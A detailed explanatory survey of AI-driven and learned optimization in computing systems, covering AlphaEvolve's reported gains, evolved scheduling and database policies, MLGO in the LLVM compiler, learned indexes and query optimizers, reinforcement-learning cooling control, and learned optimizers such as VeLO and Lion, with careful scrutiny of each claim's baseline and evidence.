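The kernel became 23% faster and training took 1% less time. If "23% faster" means the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law it had taken about 5% of training time. If it means the kernel took 23% less time, it had taken 0.01/0.23, or about 4%. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have shortened training by only 4% to 5%. The estimate is rough because Google gives the 1% as a round number.

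AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others in a text. This time it edited code that a compiler had already generated and optimized for running a large model on GPUs. It made the kernel 32% faster and the steps just before and after it 15% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts later confirmed that the final code was correct for every input. Novikov and colleagues do not report how much faster the whole model ran.

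The chip result is weaker. AlphaEvolve edited the source code of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit to reduce the circuit's area and power use. It removed some unnecessary bits, and the TPU's designers checked that the circuit still worked. But the synthesis tools that later turn this code into logic gates independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip probably gained little or nothing, although the designers had a simpler circuit earlier.

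### The claims of May 2026

A year later, Novikov and colleagues listed further uses inside Google. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist for AI, wrote that AlphaEvolve had proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that is now part of the next generation of TPUs. The announcement includes no figures for how much area, power or time the circuit saves.

The announcement gives a figure for Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner stores new records in sorted batches and merges them later so that searches have fewer batches to look through. Each merge writes the same records to storage again. AlphaEvolve changed the heuristics that control the merging and reduced write amplification, the ratio of data written to data users asked to save, by 20%. Merging less often also reduces writing, but it tends to slow down reading, so the 20% is hard to judge without figures for read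 speed. The announcement also mentions a reduction of nearly 9% in the storage that software takes up, which is probably Magellan's 8.79%.

Another claim is that AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor, and a replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. The claim seems to come from *ArchAgent*, a 2026 study in which Gupta, Jain and colleagues connected AlphaEvolve to a public processor simulator. They searched for a policy that would suit 11 public traces, which are recordings of programs running in Google's data centres.

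After two days, the best policy made a simulated four-core processor 8.2% faster than the simple rule of discarding whatever has gone unused for longest. SHiP, the best earlier policy on these traces, was 2.9% faster than that rule, while Mockingjay, the leading policy on a standard set of benchmark programs, was 9.5% slower. Mockingjay was evidently not designed for programs like these, which left plenty of room for improvement. On the standard benchmark, which researchers have worked on for years, the policy found by an 18-day search beat Mockingjay by only 0.9%.

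The final test of the two-day policy used longer stretches of the same 11 traces, so it doesn't show how the policy would handle other programs. *Agentic Architect* (2026) describes a policy that another search evolved from Mockingjay. The evolved policy beat Mockingjay by about 0.5% on the main tests, but both did much worse on Google traces that the search had not used.

The cache gains also come entirely from simulation. An inaccurate simulator can still pick the best design if its errors affect all the candidates about equally. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into a simulator of the systems that run language models and constructed 29 pairs of workloads. In each pair, the same error changed which design came out best for one workload but not for the other. Google could rule out this problem for Borg by measuring the fleet, but nobody has yet reported such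 a check for the cache policy.

### Customers' results

Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers from December 2025 and made it generally available on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collected results from early users:

- The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates.
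- FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%, saving staff more than 15,000 km of travel.
- Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, improved key measures of forecasting accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by over 90% on benchmark datasets.
- The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% after 200 rounds.

The seller chose these examples and lists no failed attempts. The size of each gain also depends on how well the customer had tuned the old program, which outsiders can't see. A summary can also overstate a customer's result. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius credit the advertising company WPP with a 10% gain in prediction accuracy, but the WPP data scientist they quote puts it at 5% to 10%, depending on the use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran AlphaEvolve on the supercomputer Frontier, called the work "an encouraging first step"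 and gave no figure for any speed-up.

### Results that others can repeat

One of Google's own projects is described in a public paper, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but the computation takes between 100 and 100,000 times more computing resources. Researchers from Google and the Georgia Institute of Technology used AlphaEvolve to speed up two such encryption schemes. They ran the search on 100 TPUs and had their results within 24 hours.

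In one scheme, AlphaEvolve cut the time for bootstrapping, a central and slow operation, from 10 milliseconds to 4 by making three changes to the code. It grouped the rounds of a loop in eights so that the chip could reuse data instead of reloading it. It also split a large array in two so that the chip could load some of the data while calculating with the rest. The largest saving came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers, which was unnecessary because the number format could already hold every value. In the other scheme, two common operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

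Gorantala and colleagues first tried to speed up polynomial multiplication alone, but this didn't make the whole operation faster. They succeeded when they scored candidates on the complete bootstrap. They also had to extend the tests, which at first didn't check every value in a lookup table. The three bootstrapping changes are in Google's open-source library Jaxite, and Google Cloud rents out the same type of TPU, so anyone can repeat the timings.

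Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have done the broadest work outside Google. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that research on the performance of computer systems is well suited to automated search. Running a scheduler or a database shows whether it has become faster, the code that needs to change is often short, and simulators let researchers test each change with few resources. Their follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), tested three open search tools, each with two language models, on ten research problems. Each run had 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment three times. A run cost no more than $30, excluding the hours or days people spent setting up each problem.

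On eight of the ten problems, at least one of the six combinations of tool and model beat the human method on average. None did on the other two, which were sending data between clouds cheaply and organizing a team of AI agents.

The largest speed-up was in balancing the load of a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network with many parts, called "experts", only a few of which work on each input. Operators spread the experts across GPUs and rearrange them as demand changes. An open-source program from the Chinese company DeepSeek took 693 milliseconds to plan a new arrangement, and an unpublished one from a leading AI company took 19.5 milliseconds. ShinkaEvolve found a program that takes 1.51 milliseconds and balances the load equally well. It sorts the experts by load and assigns them to the GPUs in order, reversing direction after each pass, and it calculates all the positions at once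 instead of looping through the experts.

That is the source of the follow-up's headline "13×" figure, which needs some qualification. Outsiders can run the DeepSeek comparison but not the one with the unpublished program. The result also seems unusually good for ShinkaEvolve, whose average scores on this problem were slightly below the human baseline with both language models. The speedup applies only to planning a new arrangement, so by Amdahl's law the model itself may run only slightly faster.

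Another problem was to finish a job by a deadline as cheaply as possible using "spot instances", spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less but can become unavailable at any moment. The best evolved policy saved 6% more on average than an award-winning published method, and up to 35% more on individual records of machine availability. Only two of the six combinations beat the published method on average. When jobs could move between regions, an evolved policy cost 17% less than a multi-region version of the published method. Cheng and colleagues also list a 26% saving, but against a baseline limited to one region.

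Some of the searches may be reproducing known methods instead of finding new ones. For scheduling database transactions as they arrive, the search started from a random scheduler and ended with the best published algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues think was probably in the language model's training data. They knew of no published solution for scheduling when the whole batch is known in advance. In that case, the search produced schedules that took 60% less time than those from the published algorithm.

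*AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026), a third study from the group, deals with systems that are slow to test. Trying one change to the memory management of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, takes over an hour, so hundreds of rounds would take weeks. The researchers had language models improve a simulator alongside the candidate policies, and they corrected the simulator using measurements of several known policies on the real database. The resulting policy found the data it needed in memory 19.8% more often than the best existing method and reduced the volume of data moving to and from storage by 11.4%. Another task was rewriting queries into faster equivalents, and there the candidates could run on the real database. The best policy cut average waiting time by a factor of 5.4 on one standard benchmark and 6.8 on another. The code and data for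 these experiments are public.

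## Trained models that replace hand-written rules

Google's engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's short scheduling formula to a trained network partly because they could read the formula. Other teams have instead built a neural network into the running system to make a certain kind of decision. A network can combine more measurements than an engineer could balance in a hand-written rule, and further training can fit it to a particular building or set of programs. However, engineers can no longer read the reasons for a decision.

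Researchers have tried replacing hand-written rules with trained models in compilers, databases and cooling systems. In a compiler or a database, ordinary code around the model keeps the results correct, so a bad decision only wastes time or memory. Cooling is riskier, because a bad decision can leave a building too warm.

### Inlining, one call at a time

A compiler decides one call at a time whether to inline, and each decision changes the code that the next one applies to. Suppose foo calls bar, which calls baz, and one short function could do the work of all three. The compiler can reduce them to that short function only if it inlines both calls. A real program contains thousands of calls, so a choice that looks poor by itself may prove useful many decisions later.

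MLGO, a Google project, added neural networks to the LLVM compiler for decisions such as whether to inline a function call. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes 11 numbers about each call and outputs a yes or no. The numbers include the lengths of the calling and called functions, how many callers each has, how many of the call's arguments are constants, and the total number of functions and calls in the file.

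The ideal training reward for a decision would be the number of bytes it saves. If inlining makes the caller 20 bytes longer but lets the compiler delete a 60-byte function that has no other callers, it saves 40 bytes. If the function has other callers and must stay, inlining adds 20 bytes. But LLVM decides whether to inline a call before it generates machine code, so these sizes don't exist yet. Trofin and colleagues instead compiled each file, compared its size with the size under LLVM's own heuristic, and gave every decision in the file the same reward based on that comparison. This hides which decisions helped, so training needs more data.

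To shorten the training, the network was first taught to imitate LLVM's heuristic and then improved with reinforcement learning. It was also trained with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the weights and moves them towards the changes that produced smaller programs. With the same small network, reinforcement learning cut code size by 4.95% in about 12 hours with 100 parallel workers, while evolution strategies reached 3.74% in 60 hours with 488 workers. A deeper network, trained with evolution strategies for about 150 hours, reached 5.94%. All reductions are relative to LLVM's most aggressive setting for small code.

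The networks also worked on programs they were not trained on. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022) reports savings of 3% to 7% on several programs and 6.3% on Fuchsia, a Google operating system for small devices. The savings were only slightly smaller on software that had changed for three months since the training. Google's slides in *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM* (Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, 2022) mention savings of "up to 20%", presumably a best case.

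Trofin, in *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*, points out that a compiler must be correct, fast and deterministic, and calls these requirements "antithetic to ML". MLGO meets them by limiting what the network can do. LLVM checks which calls it may legally inline, and the network chooses only among those. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so the same source code always gives the same program and developers can reuse parts already compiled. If the network makes bad choices on unusual code, a hard limit on code growth stops it. Running the network adds about 1% to total compilation time.

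### Deciding which value loses its register

A program usually has more values in use than the processor has registers. When no register is free, the compiler has to evict a value, which means storing it in memory and loading it back later. Suppose one register holds a number that a loop uses a million times and another holds one that the program needs once, at the end. Evicting the second adds one store and one load, while evicting the first could add a million loads.

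MLGO's second network chooses which value to evict. Timing whole programs is too slow and noisy for training, so the reward is a proxy based on the extra loads and stores its decisions cause. *MLGO Regalloc* (Brevdo, Li and colleagues, 2021) reported that selected Google applications could then answer 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. Trofin argues that even half a percent matters at Google's scale because it saves machines and electricity.

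According to Trofin's slides, Google began using the inlining network in Fuchsia around 2020 and in Chrome for Android in mid-2022. Google has used the register network on software such as Google Search since 2022. LLVM's documentation page *Machine Learning* lists trained models for only these two decisions.

Inlining for speed is harder because there is no equally convenient proxy. Trofin calls finding a good reward for speed the main challenge. Compilers can use profiles, which record how often each part of a program ran, but these lose detail during inlining, and caches make running times hard to predict. Magellan evolved its inlining rule by timing a whole compiler, and the final rule beat LLVM's by 0.61%.

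Magellan also searched for a rule that sets the order in which the compiler assigns registers to values. The search ended with a constant, which gives every value the same priority. Chen and colleagues report that a large search application ran only 0.15% slower with this constant than with LLVM's elaborate rule.

### Language models that set the compiler's options

A compiler improves code in many steps, called passes, and the best passes and their best order depend on the program. An ordinary tuner can find a good order by compiling the program thousands of times. Researchers have trained language models to predict a good order with far fewer compilations.

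*Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024) describes models that Meta trained on 546 billion tokens (fragments of text) of compiler code and machine code. A version adapted to reduce code size achieved 77% of the improvement that a tuning search found. In *Compiler-R1* (2025), Pan, Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model that tries optimization passes and receives the results. On average over seven datasets, the passes it chose produced 8.46% fewer instructions than LLVM's smallest-code setting. These are instructions in the compiler's internal version of the program, so their number is a proxy for both size and speed.

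*AutoPass* (2026) goes further by measuring how fast the compiled program runs. Its language models need no special training. They repeatedly edit the list of passes, using the compiler's reports and the running time. Every model tested produced faster programs.

In all of these systems, the compiler still makes the changes to the code. Asking a language model to rewrite the code directly is less reliable, and the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) cites a comparison in which language models struggled to optimize large programs that way. Using a model to choose passes also has a drawback, because the model must work on each program separately, while an inlining network or a rule like Magellan's takes one long search and can then be used on every program.

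### An index as a guess

A database uses an index to find a record without reading the whole table. The usual index for sorted records is a B-tree. Each step of a search compares the key being looked up with the keys on one page, which narrows the range of possible records. With 100 keys per page, the range shrinks from 100 million records to 1 million, then to 10,000, then to 100.

Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a B-tree is already a kind of model, since it takes a key and predicts the record's position to within one page. Any other model that predicts positions can replace it, as long as the database can correct the errors.

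Suppose a table has ten records, and the model is the straight line (key − 100) / 10, rounded to the nearest whole number:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 100 | 104 | 107 | 112 | 141 | 153 | 168 | 172 | 181 | 190 |
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

When the database builds the index, it runs the model on every key and records the worst errors. Here a record is at most two places after the guess (key 112) and at most one place before it (key 168). To find key 112, the database calculates a guess of 1 and searches positions 0 to 3. The search also detects missing keys. For key 120 the guess is 2, so the record would have to be in positions 1 to 4. Those positions hold 104, 107, 112 and 141, so the table has no record with key 120.

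Whether this is faster than a B-tree depends on how long the model takes to run. Kraska and colleagues estimate that one step of a B-tree takes about 50 processor cycles and narrows the range by a factor of 100. A processor can do at least 400 simple calculations in that time, so a model is faster if it can use them to narrow the range by more than a factor of 100. In their first attempt, they trained a small neural network on the timestamps of 200 million web-server records. Each prediction took at least 80,000 nanoseconds, compared with about 300 for a B-tree.

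Most of that time was overhead from software designed for much larger networks. The researchers replaced it with generated C++ code, which could run simple models in about 30 nanoseconds. They also had to improve accuracy. The positions of the keys follow a curve that is smooth overall but irregular in detail, so a single small model can narrow 100 million records to thousands but rarely to hundreds. The researchers therefore arranged the models in a hierarchy. The first model's rough estimate of a key's position determines which of many small models to use next, and each of these covers only part of the data.

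In tests on tables that do not change, Kraska and colleagues found that their learned indexes were up to 70% faster than B-trees optimized for the processor's cache and used about a tenth of the memory.

Database researchers had spent decades improving traditional indexes, and many doubted that learned indexes would beat the best of them. *SOSD* (Kipf, Marcus and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark with real data to test this, and in early results the learned indexes often won. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) then compared three learned designs with several carefully tuned traditional ones on four real datasets. The learned designs could still win when the data did not change and the whole table was held in memory as one continuous array. Kraska co-authored both papers, so this support did not come from the sceptics.

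### Making room for new records

Adding records breaks the simple version. If someone adds keys 101, 102 and 103 to the example, every later record moves up three places. Key 112 is now at position 6, but the model still predicts position 1, and a search of positions 0 to 3 would miss it. The database could recalculate the worst errors, which would widen the search from four positions to six, or it could fit a new line. Either way, adding three records requires processing the whole table, whereas a B-tree rearranges only a few pages.

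A more flexible search always finds the record. The database looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places from the guess until it passes the key, then searches the last interval. This takes longer as the guesses get worse.

Later designs were meant to move fewer records. ALEX, a learned index from 2020, leaves empty slots throughout the array so that a new record can usually go close to its predicted place. When part of the array fills up, ALEX enlarges or splits that part and retrains only its model.

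Another option is a storage system that never inserts into old data, such as Spanner, which stores data in sorted batches. A finished batch does not change, so the database can fit a model to it once and discard the model at the next merge. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) and *Evaluating Learned Indexes in LSM-tree Systems* (2025) apply learned indexes to databases outside the original in-memory setting, and the second focuses on this kind of storage.

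### Choosing how to run a query

Besides finding single records, a database answers queries that combine several conditions. Suppose a shop wants to list all customers in Oslo who bought a recalled kettle. If the shop has 50,000 orders from Oslo and sold 20 of the kettles, starting with the kettle sales is far quicker than starting with the Oslo orders, though both give the same list. The database's query optimizer uses estimates of these numbers to choose a plan, so a bad estimate can lead to a very slow one.

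*Neo* (2019) presents a system that uses a neural network to build the whole plan for a database query, including which tables to combine first, which indexes to use and which method to use for each step. Neo first learns from the plans of PostgreSQL's optimizer, then improves by running its own plans and measuring how long they take. In the researchers' tests on commercial databases, Neo's plans eventually ran faster than those from the databases' own optimizers.

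A year later, some of the same researchers wrote in *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) that learned optimizers had brought few practical gains because they took long to train, adapted poorly to changes, and made some queries very slow. A few bad plans can cancel the gains from many good ones. If a hundred queries take one second each, and a new optimizer makes 99 of them 10% faster but one of them 30 times slower, the total rises from 100 seconds to about 119.

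Bao keeps the database's existing query optimizer and gives it hints, such as not to use a certain method of combining tables. For each query, the optimizer produces a plan under each of 48 sets of hints, and a neural network predicts how long each plan will take. Bao usually runs the plan with the shortest predicted time, but it sometimes tries one whose running time is uncertain, and it learns from the result. In its developers' experiments, Bao learned useful strategies about ten times as fast as earlier learned optimizers.

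Hints limit the damage but don't rule it out. *HERO* (2024), which proposes a competing system, describes Bao's predictions as unreliable and its training as long. Producing a plan for every set of hints also delays the start of the query. HERO's developers had a reason to stress these weaknesses, but Microsoft's engineers evidently worried about bad plans too.

Microsoft adapted the idea for SCOPE, its system for processing very large datasets. According to *HERO*, the production version changes only one hint at a time and compares the new plan with the old one in a controlled test before adopting it. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022) reports that the system can find better plans without causing too many slowdowns. However, changing one hint at a time makes the search space much smaller, excluding any improvement that needs two changes at once.

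### Cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling equipment has many settings that affect one another. For example, colder water from the cooling towers takes more electricity to produce but lets the chillers (large refrigeration machines) run more efficiently. The best balance depends on the weather and how much heat the building produces, and engineers have traditionally written fixed rules to set it.

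*DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on Google's sensor records. One group predicted the data centre's future energy efficiency. Others predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject settings that would break the operating limits. Operators carried out the system's recommendations themselves.

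Data centre operators found it laborious to carry out the AI's recommendations by hand and asked for a system that could act on its own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one that adjusts the cooling equipment every five minutes. It rejects any action whose outcome its neural networks cannot predict confidently. The system in the cloud then checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's own control system checks it again. If something goes wrong, control returns to the hand-written rules, and operators can switch to them at any time. The engineers also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allows, giving up some savings for safety.

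Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, took a similar method to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their controller did the following:

1. It drew about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits on the equipment.
2. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits.
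3. It discarded combinations that might break a limit, with a wider safety margin where the networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement, and occasionally explored a less certain one.

The fixed limits always hold, but the 24 predicted ones hold only if the predictions are right. The limits were also hard to write down, because building managers could recognize a violation but had never had to list every rule precisely. Some combinations of rules left no permitted action, and in a few cases the limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too.

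The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the controller had to learn from the buildings. One building produces only about 300 measurements a day. Less than a year of older records was available, and they showed little about the effect of changing the settings, because the old controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied them. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, often without using the settings at all. Such predictions are accurate on old data but useless for choosing a setting. The standard error score did not reveal this problem, so the researchers wrote tests that changed one setting slightly, such as a chiller's target temperature, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected.

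The buildings also changed during the trials. Sensors drifted, and dirt made the chillers less efficient until someone cleaned them, so the researchers retrained the networks every day.

Some experts would not call the data-centre system reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the 2022 trials but excludes Google's data centres, pending public evidence that the controller did more than predict outcomes and optimize over them. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe their own algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. Their algorithm chooses actions by predicting their results, so the disagreement is largely about what to call the method.

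### Percentages of different things

The announcements give savings of 9% to 40%, but the figures measure different quantities against different baselines:

| System | Saving | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, 2016 | 40% | Energy for cooling | The site without the recommendations |
| Data centres, 2018 | 12%, rising to about 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Past performance |
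| University campus, 2022 | 9% | Energy for the chiller plant | Tuned rules, on alternating days |
| Mixed-use building, 2022 | 13% | Energy for the chiller plant | Tuned rules, on alternating days |

Cooling is a small part of an efficient data centre's electricity use. Operators measure efficiency with PUE, the building's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computers. Suppose a building has a PUE of 1.12, with its computers using 100 units of energy and everything else, the overhead, using 12. If cooling accounts for 4.5 of the 12, cutting cooling energy by 40% saves 1.8 units. That is 15% of the overhead, the other figure that Evans and Gao give, but 1.6% of the building's total.

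The two figures are easy to confuse. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still presents Google's system as the industry's most visible use of machine learning, and credits it with a 15% improvement in PUE itself. That would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it. The magazine's figures date from 2016, so they don't show how well the system performs today.

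The 2022 trials are smaller but better controlled. The old and new controllers alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues ignored the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They had tuned the old rules beforehand, so a typical building might save more. The 2018 figure compares the system with past performance and could include the effects of other changes to the data centres.

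Even so, the 9% and 13% savings may not hold for a whole year. The controller saved most when the weather was cool and demand was low, because it had little room to adjust equipment running near its limit. Both trials took place as the seasons changed, so they provide less evidence about the hottest months.

### The old rules stay in place

When a hand-written rule fails, an engineer can find the responsible line and change it. Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up this ability and suggested other repairs. The engineer first adds the failing program to the training data and retrains the network. If that doesn't help, the network may lack important information about the code, which the engineer has to identify. The last resort is to have a machine-learning expert change the training method. At the time, the researchers had little experience with such repairs.

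When a fault holds up a release and needs a quicker fix, the engineer can return to an earlier network or use the hand-written heuristic for the file that causes the trouble. The engineer can also train a special network for that one file, which takes about a day on a powerful workstation.

Most of these systems still need the rules they were meant to replace. LLVM uses its hand-written heuristics unless a developer turns the networks on, and Google's cooling system falls back on the operators' rules. Bao can't produce a query plan without the old optimizer. Neo is the exception, since it needs an existing optimizer only at the start. Keeping the old rules makes failures less serious, but somebody has to maintain both the rules and the network.

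These systems adapt less when unexpected behavior would do more harm. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks daily because the buildings kept changing, and Bao learns from each query it runs. LLVM's networks do not adapt between releases, because developers need identical results from identical code. A company can still adapt them to its own software, but only if it collects the code and runs the training itself.

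The training software adds to the maintenance work. *Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis* (Grossman, 2025) removed a part of LLVM that estimated the size of functions to provide rewards during training. The developers had changed their training methods, and the code had been unused for a couple of years but still needed maintenance. Choosing the network's inputs also takes work. The inliner had 32 hand-picked inputs by the time *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* (VenkataKeerthy, 2025) added automatically learned descriptions of the code, which are intended to eventually replace the hand-picked inputs.

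Outsiders have had trouble judging such improvements, because Google trained and tested many of the networks on its own software. *[RFC] MLGO*, a post on the LLVM forum, records that LLVM's developers agreed in late 2025 to create an easily accessible benchmark for both size and speed. The benchmark could also help compare the networks with evolved rules like Magellan's, which engineers can edit directly. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether evolving code has any advantage over training a network for finding good decisions, since both need the same slow measurements.

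## Learned and discovered optimizers for training

Every network in the last section got its weights through training, which follows a hand-written rule called an optimizer. At each step, the training program measures the network's error, called the loss, on a small batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change to each weight. Researchers have looked for better optimizers by training a second network to compute the weight changes and by searching for a better formula.

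The simplest optimizer subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient g from each weight w:

w ← w − αg

The multiple α, called the learning rate, has to suit every weight, although some gradients may be thousands of times larger than others. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, adjusts the step for each weight by keeping two running averages:

- m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
- v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
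- w ← w − αm/√v

This leaves out a correction for early steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one weight's gradient is always 100 and another's is always 0.01, m/√v is 1 for both, so both move by α. If a gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the positive and negative values nearly cancel in m but not in v, so the weight moves by only about 0.05α per step. AdamW, the usual version today, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

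### Training a network to train networks

A learned optimizer replaces the update formula with a small neural network. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest attempt so far. For each weight in the model, a tiny network with two layers of four units takes in recent gradients and outputs the change to that weight. Since it handles one weight at a time, it works on models of any size. For each weight matrix, a larger network takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and sets the tiny network's weights.

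Training a learned optimizer takes two nested loops. The inner loop uses the current version of the optimizer to train a model from scratch and records the final loss. The outer loop adjusts the optimizer's weights to lower that loss, then repeats the process with other models.

Long inner loops take a lot of compute because every adjustment in the outer loop needs complete training runs. Stopping each run early takes less, but it favours optimizers that make quick progress at the start and do poorly later. Long runs are also extremely sensitive to small changes in the optimizer. Suppose the model has a single weight w and the loss is w²/2, so the gradient is w and each step with learning rate α multiplies w by 1 − α. After 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 1.9 shrinks w by a factor of more than 10⁴⁵, while 2.1 makes it more than 10⁴¹ times larger. Differentiating the result with respect to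 the optimizer's settings gives little useful guidance near such an abrupt change. Metz and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, as MLGO's developers had, because averaging over many slightly altered optimizers makes the change more gradual.

VeLO's training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips at a time, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times the computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The training tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers.

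Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each short enough to run on one chip in under an hour. Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed more steps on every task to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. It needed over four times as many on about half of the tasks and over 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a close variant of AdamW, on more than 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials on each task and VeLO had none.

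These tasks resembled VeLO's training tasks. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer.

### VeLO on an outside benchmark

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a target. To set the target for each task, the researchers ran every optimizer several times, took its median result after 75% of the time allowed, and used the best of these medians. They used default settings for all the hand-designed optimizers.

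Adam reached the training target on all four tasks, while VeLO reached it on only one. This is a serious failure because VeLO was trained to reduce training loss quickly. VeLO also turned out to need tuning. It must be given the number of training steps in advance, and it adjusts its updates to make faster progress when that number is lower. Giving it 75% of the true number let it reach the training target it had missed on an advertising task, but made it miss the target it had reached on a task about molecules.

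VeLO did best on validation data, which the models had not trained on. It reached three of the four targets, while NAdamW reached two and Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this was partly luck, because several of the models were overfitting, or learning details specific to the training data, and VeLO's slower progress limited this. Still, users care more about validation results than training loss, so the test undermines VeLO's claimed speed but doesn't show that VeLO is useless. The test also covers only four tasks.

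### How a search arrived at Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for an optimizer that people could read. Each candidate was a short program that received the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returned the change to the weights. Its statements could use any of 45 mathematical functions. The search could modify a candidate by inserting a statement, deleting one, or changing one of a statement's inputs.

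Good programs are rare in this space. The best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW, so the evolutionary search started from AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that changed only AdamW's settings, even with four times as much compute for that search. The improvement therefore came from the program's structure as well as its settings.

The evaluator trained a small model with each candidate, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The models the optimizers were intended for were more than 10,000 times larger. In half the runs, scores on the small models kept rising after performance on larger ones had begun to fall. The researchers therefore tested the promising programs on tasks ten times larger, then tested those that still beat the baseline on tasks 100 times larger. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, a small fraction of the compute used to train VeLO.

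The winning program contained several odd steps. With its constants rounded, its core was:

- m = 0.1g + 0.9v
- v = 1.1m − 0.1g
- update = m/√(m²)

The last line is a roundabout way to compute the sign of m, which is 1 or −1. Substituting the first line into the second gives v = 0.01g + 0.99v, an ordinary running average. The program therefore needs only one stored variable. The researchers also removed an arcsine, a step that limited the size of the gradient, and a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used. They named the simplified version Lion. In the notation used for Adam, with λ for the strength of the weight decay, it is:

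- u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
- w ← w − α(u + λw)
- m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly the learning rate α at each step. When a gradient alternates between 1 and −1, Adam hardly moves the weight, while Lion moves it back and forth by the full α. Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate, a tenth of AdamW's in the settings Chen and colleagues list. It also needs its two different averages, since versions that took the sign of a single average did worse than AdamW.

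Lion stores one number per weight instead of the two that AdamW stores. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, this saves 30 GB if each number takes four bytes. Training one image model required at least 16 TPUs with AdamW but only 8 with Lion.

### Lion against AdamW

Lion's largest gains were on image models. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%. The gain shrank to 0.65 percentage points when the training images were varied more strongly, and it was 0.1 points on an older type of network. Lion also trained an image generator to AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Google has used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads.

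The evidence for language models is weaker. On two small text datasets, Lion was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens. They saw no difference in how well the models predicted text when trained with Lion or with a memory-saving variant of Adam.

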